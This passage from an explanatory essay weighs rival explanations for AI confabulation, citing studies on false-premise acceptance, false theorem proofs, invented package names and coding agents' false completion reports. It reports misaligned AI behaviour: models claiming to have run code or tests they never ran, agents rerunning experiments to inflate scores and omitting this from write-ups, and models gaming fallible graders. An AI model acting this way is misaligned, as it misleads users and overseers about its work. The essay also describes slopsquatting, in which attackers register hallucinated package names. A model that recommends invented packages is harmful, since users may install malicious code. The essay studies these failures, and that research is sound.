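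Ignorance explains only part of this. Even when GPT-4o answered every direct question about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts on only 53% of the loaded questions. GPT-4o also did better on direct questions when the correct answer was yes (89.5%) than when it was no (63.6%). The researchers compare this to the human habit of avoiding open disagreement. The models accepted false premises even though nothing in the prompts suggested which position the user wanted the party to hold.

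### Proofs of false theorems

A request to prove something presupposes that it is true. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had a model turn them into plausible but false theorems, which a former Olympiad medalist checked and refined. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40, an incorrect value. The final set had 501 problems. GPT-5, the best of eleven models, produced a "proof" of the false statement 28.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, did so 70.1% of the time.

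For problems that originally required a proof, Petrov and colleagues also compared false theorems whose true versions a model could prove with those whose true versions it could not.

| Model | False proofs where it solved the original | False proofs where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.3% |

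Most models invented proofs more often on problems they could not solve, as the view predicts, though Grok 4 hardly changed. Difficulty could also contribute in a simpler way, since the false versions of hard problems may be harder to spot.

Petrov and colleagues call the behavior sycophancy. To support this, they also asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the user's framing, rather than the model's own understanding, determines which side the model argues. But a model that simply follows instructions would do the same, whether or not it had learned to please people. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a neutral request, such as "prove or disprove this". The closest the study comes is an instruction to check whether the problem is correct before solving it, which lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's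 rate of false proofs by 34 points, to about 36%.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by deference to the user's beliefs. The user asked the model to propose a theorem, the researchers replaced its reply with a false theorem from their set, and the user then asked for a proof, so the theorem appeared to be the model's own idea. GPT-5 and one other strong model behaved much as before, and the weaker models produced even more false proofs, by up to 15.6 points. A model can apparently build on a false statement even when the statement didn't come from the user, although the user in this experiment did still want a proof.

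Some newer models have improved greatly. In a related test called BrokenArXiv, Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove false statements drawn from recent research papers. When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have succeeded. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 replies. It identified the statement as false in 77 and admitted failing to prove it in the other 91. Other recent models do much worse. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% on the three latest editions. No open model beat 66.7% either.

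### Agreement without an aim to please

If going along with the prompt is enough to produce these results, "sycophancy" may suggest the wrong cause. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that a sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, and that language models have no advantage to gain. They propose "complacency" for a model's tendency to go along with what a user writes because its training data, rewards and design favor agreement over correction. A request such as "Explain why X is true" leads the model to assemble material in favor of X. The user may then mistake the answer for an independent judgment, when it largely restates the user's own assumption in more fluent prose. Germani and Spitale recommend asking "Is X true or false? Explain why" instead.

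The paper offers a conceptual argument and no experiments. It makes a good case that agreement requires no motive, but the preference-training view doesn't require one either. Germani and Spitale themselves list rewards among the causes of complacency, and they attribute GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 to raters who had rewarded cheerful and supportive answers. Their argument therefore leaves open how much of the agreement comes from preference data.

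### What the view predicts

If this view is right, models should invent most often when their training data contains little about a subject but mentions its names often. The invented details should resemble the usual answer, whether or not the user wants it to be true. Rewording the request should have a large effect on the inventions, but changing only what the user hopes for should have none.

The tenants' example shows how wording could imitate a directional bias. Suppose that a chatbot leans toward agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Asked "Does the building allow dogs?", it invents the answer that dogs are allowed 65% of the time. Asked "Does the building ban dogs?", it invents that answer only 35% of the time. It ignores what the tenant hopes for. If 80% of dog owners choose the first wording and 80% of tenants with an allergy choose the second, their results are:

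dog owners told that dogs are allowed: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%

tenants with an allergy told that dogs are allowed: 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 41%

In the chat logs, answers would favor what each group wanted by 18 points. This difference would disappear if an experimenter gave both groups the same question. If instead raters had taught the model to deliver good news, some difference would remain.

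Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested how wording affects models' answers on matters of opinion. They added a phrase to each prompt that leaned toward one answer or its opposite, and varied its grammatical form and certainty. Commands generally moved the answers most and questions least. When Llama 4 Scout judged which of two texts was better, strongly worded commands scored 1.83 on the paper's logarithmic scale, meaning the model chose a given text about 68 times as often when the phrase leaned toward it as when the phrase leaned away. Strongly worded questions scored 0.02, a difference of about 5%. On debate topics, however, questions still affected Gemma 3, a small Google model, which was up to twice as likely to say yes when the phrase leaned that way. Rewording can thus reduce the influence of a user's suggestion without always removing it. The added phrases expressed opinions,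 not hopes, and the tasks had no correct answers, so the study did not test whether models invent facts.

### The reply from preference training

Someone who blames preference training can accept most of this and reply that such training can strengthen a model's habit of accepting premises. Raters who cannot check whether a study on chess and school grades exists may well prefer a reply that supplies one, and a model trained on many such preferences will accept more premises. Sharma and colleagues found that answers are more likely to be preferred when they agree with the user's beliefs, which makes this plausible.

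BrokenMath offers tentative evidence of the same process with a model as the judge. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models write four answers to each problem and then pick the best one. This lowered the rate of false proofs by only 5 to 8 points, far less than if the models had picked an honest answer whenever one was available. These model judges often preferred the false proof, and developers also use AI judges to produce preference data.

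Models also seem to respond differently depending on whose opinion the prompt contains. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models deferred more often to opinions in the first person ("I think the answer is X") than to the same opinions attributed to someone else. A model that only built on whatever the prompt contained should treat the two alike. The frequency view can also explain this difference, because people may agree more often with the person they are talking to than with someone absent, and a model could have learned that pattern from text.

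The results on false theorems partly support the reply. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon handled the same requests very differently, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation, and how developers build and train a model must matter too. The difference need not come from preference training, which doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. In most of the comparisons that Shapira and colleagues ran on public reward models, the models favored correcting the user.

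Questions with unwelcome premises would separate the two explanations better. A worried dog owner might ask, "Why does this building ban dogs?" A model that generally accepts premises will invent a reason for the ban as readily as it invents a welcome feature. If preference training has taught the model to favor good news, it should accept welcome premises more often than unwelcome ones, and the gap should be smaller in the same model before that training.

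## The view that models invent to satisfy the scorer, not the user

A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, might tell a programmer that it has fixed a bug and that the tests pass, although it never ran them. The programmer hoped to hear this, but a third view holds that the hope did not influence the reply. Developers train such models on many tasks, and a scorer, often a program or another model, grades each attempt. If attempts that look finished score higher than attempts that admit a gap, the model learns to make its work look finished, and would do so even for a programmer who hoped to hear that the repair had failed.

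This view differs from the preference-training view because a test suite or an answer key doesn't reward a reply for containing good news, whereas a rater comparing two replies may like good news for the same reasons a user would. If the scorer view is right, most false reports of finished work will be welcome, because people who assign tasks usually want them done, but the directional bias will be zero.

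### How a score can reward an invented observation

Suppose a training task asks which of four curves on a chart peaks first, but a fault has left the chart out of the prompt. The scorer checks only the final answer against a key. The correct letter earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0, including a reply that the chart is missing. A guess is right one time in four, so guessing scores better on average than reporting the problem. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for questions of fact, but here an answer also implies that the model saw the chart.

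A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows the effect step by step. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose six of eight attempts guess, one of them correctly, and the other two report that the chart is missing. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct guess has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven attempts has −0.38, so the honest reports are penalized as much as the wrong guesses. The six guesses together receive +0.76 and the two honest reports −0.76. If no guess is right, all eight rewards are equal and training changes nothing. Training therefore never reinforces reporting the missing chart, and it discourages doing so whenever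 another attempt guesses correctly.

Training also applies the advantage to the whole reply. If the lucky attempt included the words "as the chart shows", training makes those words more likely along with the answer, even though the scorer never evaluated them.

Such faults may be rare in training, but a habit learned on ordinary tasks could carry over to broken ones. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports an experiment that used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks that required tools, and tested it every 100 steps. Its task score rose steadily, and so did its rate of invented tool use when it had no tool or only an irrelevant one. The reward came from the tasks, so a preference for good news isn't needed to explain the change. However, the experiment shows only that the two rates rose together in one small model, and it concerns a tendency to overuse tools more than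 false reports to a user.

Some scorers do read the report, and they create a more direct incentive. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a tool would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. This happened without a user who wanted good news. Assurances alone may not earn high scores, though. The paper also cites a study in which persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

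Scoring a model on outcomes doesn't necessarily encourage false reports, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded actual correctness. The view therefore depends on the reply making claims that the scorer doesn't check. In the chart example, the scorer checks only the letter, but the reply also claims that someone looked at a chart.

### Invented actions and missing images

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave an early description of the behavior after testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model often claimed to have run code although it had no tool to do so. In some conversations it said it had used its own laptop. When users challenged such claims, it tended to defend them with further inventions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety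 report issued with the later model, confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or fabricated prior experiences.

The same document contains a test close to the imagined chart question. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Two other tests gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, such as missing network access, and browsing tasks with broken tools.

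| Share of replies classed as deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the chart | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding with an insurmountable obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI attributes such behavior partly to training in which models learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. To counter it, the company trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. If the scorer view is right, a change in scoring should produce large drops like these. But o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, so the drops are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The training tasks also closely resembled the tests, with disabled tools and content deleted from requests. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions compiled by other researchers,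 the share on which the model properly abstained rose only from 44% to 53%.

The missing-image test did not vary what the user hoped for. A person asking which curve peaks first usually has no reason to hope the answer is B, so an invented "B" satisfies only their wish for an answer. The test therefore fits the scorer view better than the idea that models invent good news. It doesn't rule out preference training as the cause, because a rater who cannot see that the image is missing might also prefer an answer to an apology.

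When OpenAI reran its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026, it added two behaviors it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. An outside test found that a newer model, GPT-5.5, lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, according to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviors in coding work, and that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion.

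### How agents report real work

Deliberately broken tasks may exaggerate how often agents misreport their work. Yang and colleagues instead used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each of a random sample of sessions and compared its claims with the agent's own records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

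They also classified 339 disputed claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success. That share may be inflated, because a user who hits an error after being told that the program works is likely to complain, while one who hears that a repair failed may just ask the agent to try again. Overestimating the effect of a real change is also a different failure from reporting a test that never ran. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist. The same errors appeared when the user restarted the server, because the code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did.

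*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record of what the agent had done. All nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record. In four cases the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. This pattern fits both the scorer view and a wish to please the user. It also has a simpler cause, since an agent can easily mistake unfinished work for finished work but will seldom do the reverse.

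Smyth and colleagues tested models' reports on long but feasible tasks. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a company's payment software or a set of mathematical proofs, and to state how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one distinctive line appeared in the model's tool results. By that lenient standard, the models missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

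The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 53% of the incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Claude Opus 5 mentioned its coverage in every incomplete run but misstated it in 59% of them. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only 10% of its incomplete runs but did not mention the gap in 66%.

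The researchers distinguish this behavior from sycophancy because their prompts expressed no opinion for a model to echo. But echoing an opinion is only one way to please a user. Someone who asks for a review of every file evidently hopes to get one, and a model can infer that from the request. The results are therefore consistent with both explanations.

Results were milder on short tasks. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave fourteen combinations of model and agent software small programming jobs, and compared each agent's final message with what it had changed and run. Most combinations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut that only looked finished. A separate count covered runs with false claims about tests, unmentioned destructive commands, or almost no report after edits. Google's Gemini CLI had 5 such runs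 out of 18, Anthropic's Claude Code had 2, and most combinations had none.

Parikh's study also tested deference to the user, with scenarios in which the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, although it took the false shortcut in no more than two of its 12 runs of ordinary work. If a desire to please the user drove both behaviors, one might expect an agent that always defers to the user to overstate its work more often. With three runs per scenario, this only weakly suggests that the two behaviors have different causes.

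A report can also give a false impression of success by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how many of the same questions about a task's state could be answered from the full record of an agent's work and from its reports alone. Across 37 tasks, the share answerable from the record was 40.7 percentage points higher. The gap was still 34.8 points for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, so agents leave out a great deal even when they have no failure to hide. Some of what they omit will be detail that no user needs, and brevity alone may explain part of the gap.

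### Epoch AI's research task

The clearest example of agents making results look better for a scorer comes from a test of whether AI can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The method had to score better than a strong existing baseline, and it was compared with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. The agents had to find the idea, write the code, run the experiments and report the results without internet access.

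Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch AI allowed for slower training and excluded the inflated part of the score. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both agents nevertheless reported better numbers in their write-ups, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average beat the baseline by about 1.5 points. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol did not mention its reruns.

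The write-ups also described at length the new mechanisms, which did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions were not directly untrue, but the agents' omissions gave a false impression.

The people who set this task wanted to know whether AI could do research, so an inflated number was no use to them. But they had asked the agents to beat a baseline, which could be taken as a sign that they hoped for a win. The reruns favor the scorer view because the agents used them to raise the metric before any report existed. A model geared only toward pleasing its reader could have praised its method without using computing time on reruns.

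### What an agent can know about its own work

Unlike a model that invents a stranger's birthday, an agent reporting on its own work can usually check its claims, because the text it is working from includes the commands it issued and their results. If that record contains no test run and the agent says "the tests pass", it contradicts evidence it already has. Such a false report is harder to excuse as an honest guess, and some of these cases are not confabulation in the strict sense.

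The argument applies more to some cases than others. The prompt may not show that a file is missing. Hetzscholdt's essay points out that an upload can fail silently, so the model receives empty or garbled text and no error message. An agent may also delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are other copies of a model. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Even a complete record can be hard to use if it is long. The database agent described above had the faulty routine in front of it but overlooked the fault.

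Agents in the SWE-chat cases admitted their errors when users objected. These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model inclined to agree with users might admit to an error it had not made. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the admissions against the records, but could not resolve 56 of 395 claims this way. OpenAI's "confessions" method, which trains models to report their own shortcuts, would need similar checks.

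Even a clear contradiction between record and report does not establish that a model intended to deceive. Training that makes reports of success more likely could lead a model to write "all tests pass" at the end of a job without consulting the record. OpenAI uses "deception" for any reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, and Smyth and colleagues designed their measure to require no judgment about intent. Fable's remark about fishing is stronger evidence of intent because it shows that the model's reasoning included the purpose of the reruns. Even there, Owen and Bye consider it unclear how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence.

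The wording of a request can also change how truthful a report is. Halstead and Westover studied an OpenAI reasoning model that sometimes falsely claimed to have searched exhaustively. Its replies tended to be more truthful when they removed a comment from the prompt implying that 6340427 was prime. They point out that in one stage of training these models, the reward model scored the output without seeing the reasoning behind it, which would let a false account of that reasoning go unpenalized. But they edited the prompt after training had ended, so even if the model learned the habit from the scorer, the habit still depended on what the user wrote.

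### Telling the user's wish from the scorer's

In most of these studies, the user wanted the task done and the scorer rewarded finished work, so both explanations predict the same false report. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, the user and the scorer were the same, because the simulated users who wanted the ticket also supplied the ratings. Telling the explanations apart requires a user who would be glad to hear of a failure.

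Suppose an engineer has told a manager that no automatic tool can move the company's old database to a new system. The manager insists on a trial, so the engineer asks an agent to try, saying they hope it fails but giving no reason to expect that it will. A second engineer gives the same instructions but says they hope it succeeds. In both trials a necessary tool is broken, and the agent could hide this. An agent that wants to please the user should claim success less often to the first engineer. An agent that has learned to make its work look finished should claim success equally often to both.

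Researchers could vary the scorer too, by training two copies of a model, one with a score that favors finished-looking work and one with a score that favors reports of failure. The two explanations then predict different errors in two of the four combinations:

| | Training favored finished-looking work | Training favored reports of failure |
|---|---|---|
| User hopes for success | Both predict false success | Pleasing the user: false success. Pleasing the scorer: false failure |
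| User hopes for failure | Pleasing the user: false failure. Pleasing the scorer: false success | Both predict false failure |

GPT-5's training resembles the right-hand column, except that OpenAI rewarded admissions of failure on tasks that really were impossible, so the rewarded answers were also true. A more revealing experiment would also reward admissions of failure on tasks the model could complete. If the scorer view is right, the model would start to invent failures that no user wanted.

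An easier version of the experiment would keep the training unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt about how the work will be graded. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, even where that conflicts with honesty. An agent might respond to both the user's wishes and the scorer's criteria, and the experiment would then measure the size of each effect.

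## Invented software packages and functions

Programmers usually combine their own code with packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. They install packages from a registry, an online catalogue in which each package has its own name. Python's main registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Rust's is crates.io. A single command, such as "pip install" followed by the name, downloads a package and makes its functions available. Researchers can check thousands of the package names a model produces, because each name either is or isn't in the registry on a given day. They can seldom check claims about refund policies or unpublished studies at that scale.

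A model that writes code without checking the package registry produces package names from patterns in its training text. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, listed Python packages for working with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather forecasting centre. The list included two real packages, cffi and iris, and two nonexistent ones, ecmwfr and pyeawr. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of securehashlib, a plausible but nonexistent package for hashing passwords. Its name adds "secure" to the front of hashlib, a module in Python's standard library.

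Attackers register package names that models invent so that anyone who follows the model's advice will install their code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It requires no contact with the victim, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

A model biased toward what users want to be true might invent a package called securehashlib because someone who has to store passwords safely would be glad to find it. But a model without that bias might also invent it, by joining words from the task into a typical package name.

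### Rates in 2024 and 2026

The standard baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For the other half, Llama-2 70B turned each description of a popular package into a programming task. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

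Spracklen and colleagues got most of these names by showing each model its own code and asking which packages the code required, then asking which packages the original task required. They did not take the names from the code itself because an import statement names a module, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. Both questions imply that the task requires packages, which may have encouraged the models to name some.

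The models often invented the same package name repeatedly. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. All 16 models also invented more packages for topics that had become popular within the past year, as one would expect if they invent most where they have little training data.

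Three of the four models tested could tell real package names from their own invented ones with more than 75% accuracy when the researchers asked, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. So some invented packages are errors that the same model would correct if asked directly. The model may offer a name it has reason to doubt because the user wants one, or writing code may simply not involve checking names. Telling the models to check their names and try again lowered DeepSeek's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 13.0%, but CodeLlama's only from 26.3% to 25.5%.

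For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 replies. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. Previous versions relied on old package lists and counted some correct import statements as inventions. For the new version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries and determined whether the package existed when the model named it.

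| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Replies with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

The best of these models only matched the best model of 2024, although DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model, no longer lagged behind the commercial ones. Refusals change the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per reply, because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money and counted empty replies as refusals, so its low rate per reply doesn't show that it could detect when a package was missing.

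All five models invented more packages for the model-written tasks than for the Stack Overflow questions. Across the models, the rates were 4.8% and 5.4% on the two sets of model-written tasks, compared with 2.3% and 3.1% on the two sets of questions. Churilov suggests this is because artificial prompts differ more from the models' training text. Spracklen and colleagues built each of these tasks from the description of a popular package, so a real package for the job existed in nearly every case. A user who got an invented name would have been just as pleased with the real one. The invented names on these tasks therefore mostly stood in for real packages that the model couldn't recall, not for packages that didn't exist.

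Rates can be far lower or higher on other tasks and models. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found no invented packages in 1,134 Python programs that six models wrote for realistic tasks with well-known libraries. At the rates Churilov found for Python, about 44 to 67 of those programs would have contained one, so the difference is too large to be luck. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist. Wrongly counting parts of Python's standard library as missing packages would have raised that figure to 32.3%. In most of the paper's tests, prompts that produced longer lists of packages also produced a higher share of invented ones, possibly because a model asked for a list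 names the packages it knows and then continues with guesses.

### What the names reveal

If models invent packages because users want them, the invented packages should often offer something that no real package does. If models only combine words from the task, the names should fit the request whether or not a real package does the same job. A third possibility is that the model gets the name or location of a real package wrong.

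Churilov's most useful evidence on this is a set of 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. The paper sorts them into three categories:

| Category | Names | Times mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| In an npm scope that an organization owns | 4 | 148 |
| One edit away from a registered package | 54 | 1,571 |
| Other | 46 | 980 |

An npm scope is a prefix that only its owner can use. The four names in the first row begin with @ember, which belongs to the makers of Ember, a framework for building websites. Ember includes these modules in its main package, so its users already have the features but cannot install them separately.

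The names in the second row become registered names if one character is added, removed or replaced. They account for 58% of the mentions, and many are probably misspellings of real package names. Some will be coincidences, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short invented name can easily resemble a real one. Allowing two edits would match 81 of the 104 names, which Churilov considers too many to be informative. Even when the names are similar, the real package may not do what the user asked.

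Any wishful inventions among the shared names are therefore most likely to be in the last row, along with names made by joining task words. Churilov doesn't print the names that an attacker could register, so readers can't sort them further. The paper proposes two reasons why different models invent the same names, neither of which involves the user's hopes: tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, and models extend naming conventions too far.

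Studying the shared names is also a poor way to detect inventions that match what users want, because they make up only 104 of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented. A name that five separately trained models produce probably reflects text or conventions they all learned. A name invented to fit one user's unusual request would seldom recur in all five. In the 2024 study, 81% of distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output.

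Churilov shows a few names from outside this set, all in scopes that someone already owns. One prompt asked for code to set up OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for monitoring software. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent @opentelemetry/auto, then imported the real @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node on the next line. In another reply, it placed the nonexistent @opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger beside the real @opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http. Both invented names closely follow the form of the real ones beside them. However, these examples are not a random sample, and names in an established scope are especially likely to follow a pattern.

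Slips cannot explain all the invented names in larger collections. Of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined, only 13.4% were within two edits of a real package's name, while 48.6% were at least six edits away. Names of real JavaScript packages made up 8.7%, so a model had sometimes named a real package in the wrong language. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had been deleted from PyPI.

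In Rust, confusion about where code belongs seems more common. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that 22% of the crates (Rust's packages) in code from six models did not exist. About 45% of these errors were real modules that the models had treated as separate crates, such as "thread", which belongs to Rust's standard library. Of the remaining errors, 86% were within five edits of a real crate's name. The counts may include some correct code that the researchers' software misread. The ten most frequent inventions include "trefcell", "thashset" and "tu32", which look like the Rust terms RefCell, HashSet and u32 with a stray "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character.

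Misplaced modules and misspelled names are weak evidence of wishful invention, because the function the user wanted does exist. Many other invented names resemble no real package, but the name alone cannot show whether wishful invention produced it. A model nearly always presents a package as a solution to the user's task, so an invented name will usually suit the request, whatever its cause.

The studies above compare the spellings of invented and real package names. Comparing what the packages are supposed to do would reveal more, but no study appears to have done this. A researcher could record how the model describes each invented package and ask experienced programmers to find the closest real equivalent. If most invented packages had one, the models would mainly be misnaming things that exist. If many were described as having features that no real package has, and this happened more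 often than the same models overstate the features of real packages, wishful invention would become more plausible. The existing model-written tasks would be a convenient place to start, since the real package behind each task is known.

### When the user supplies the name

In some tests, the user's prompt already contains a made-up package, and the model can either reject it or invent the details needed to use it. These tests mainly measure whether the model accepts a false premise, as do the requests to prove false theorems.

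Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil and 91 similar ones that were possible. Some of the impossible requests named packages that did not exist, and others asked for things that are mathematically impossible. Seventeen open models, with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters, answered the impossible requests with baseless code 54% of the time and refused them 31% of the time. The models refused a possible request only once in 1,547 replies.

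One user was "on a deadline" and needed the npm package dotenv-vault-lite, which doesn't exist, to load settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, replied with installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Across all requests for nonexistent npm packages, the models did the same 94% of the time. When the prompt misspelled the name of a real package, they handled it correctly 86% of the time.

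This contrast would appear if models detected suspicious spellings but were unaffected by what users hope for. It would also appear if models were trained to please, because both users want the package to work. Correcting a typo gives them what they want, whereas reporting that a package doesn't exist disappoints them.

Differences between programming languages are harder to explain by what users want. The models accepted nonexistent Rust crates 87% of the time, Python packages 63% and Java interfaces only 33%. A Java programmer presumably hopes for a working answer as much as a JavaScript programmer does. The requests differed in more than the language, but an invented npm package may seem plausible simply because npm already has millions of loosely named packages.

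Knowledge seems to matter in another comparison too. Models with at least 80 billion parameters wrote baseless code for 32% of the theoretically impossible requests, but for 61% of those that named plausible nonexistent packages or features. The smallest models did so for 84% and 88%, respectively. Users wanted a solution in every case, so their wishes cannot explain the gap between 32% and 61%. The larger models' training data probably included many statements that some algorithms are impossible, but would have included none that a particular package had never been published. Preference training could still contribute, since Shapira and colleagues' analysis implies that a biased reward has the most effect where a model lacks reliable knowledge of the right answer.

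Dasu and colleagues also found that the tone of a request mattered. Requests presented as examples for internal documentation led to baseless code 64% of the time, compared with 43% when users said they were learning the language and 44% when they said they had a "quick question". The rate was 52% for users on a deadline, who arguably had the most to gain from a working package. This is evidence against a simple tendency to please users, but it is weak because each request appeared in only one style and the deadline group had only 24 requests. The researchers conclude that models comply more readily when a task sounds routine and already approved.

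About 19% of the baseless replies warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then provided the code anyway. Ignorance alone cannot explain these replies. They may reflect a tendency to give the user something or a learned habit of completing every task. The 19% figure is uncertain because human labels for this kind of behavior matched the AI judge's in only 67% of the cases compared.

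Two other studies found a similar difference between ordinary requests and traps. Besides their realistic tasks, Hillah and colleagues gave six models 100 prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of the 600 programs the models wrote (41%) imported something that did not exist. One prompt asked for clustering, a way of grouping similar data, with a library called pyzenith, and all six models wrote code that used it for this. A package of that name had appeared on PyPI in December 2025, but it is described as a tool for optimizing machine-learning models. The models had apparently taken both the name and the purpose from the prompt.

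Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 prompts, including some that asked for something like "the newest and most capable library" for a job. Even after a retry, their detector flagged packages on 0 to 10% of routine prompts and 40 to 73% of the most adversarial ones. A request for the newest and best library expresses a stronger wish than an ordinary request, but it also asks about recent software, which the model is less likely to know. Half of the flagged names were registered on PyPI and were flagged only because they looked suspicious, so these percentages don't measure how often the model invented packages.

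### Invented functions and product features

Models also invent functions within real packages. In one of the possible requests that Dasu and colleagues wrote, a model used the real package jose but called Jose.JWS.sign, a function the package doesn't have. A check against the registry can miss this kind of error because the package exists.

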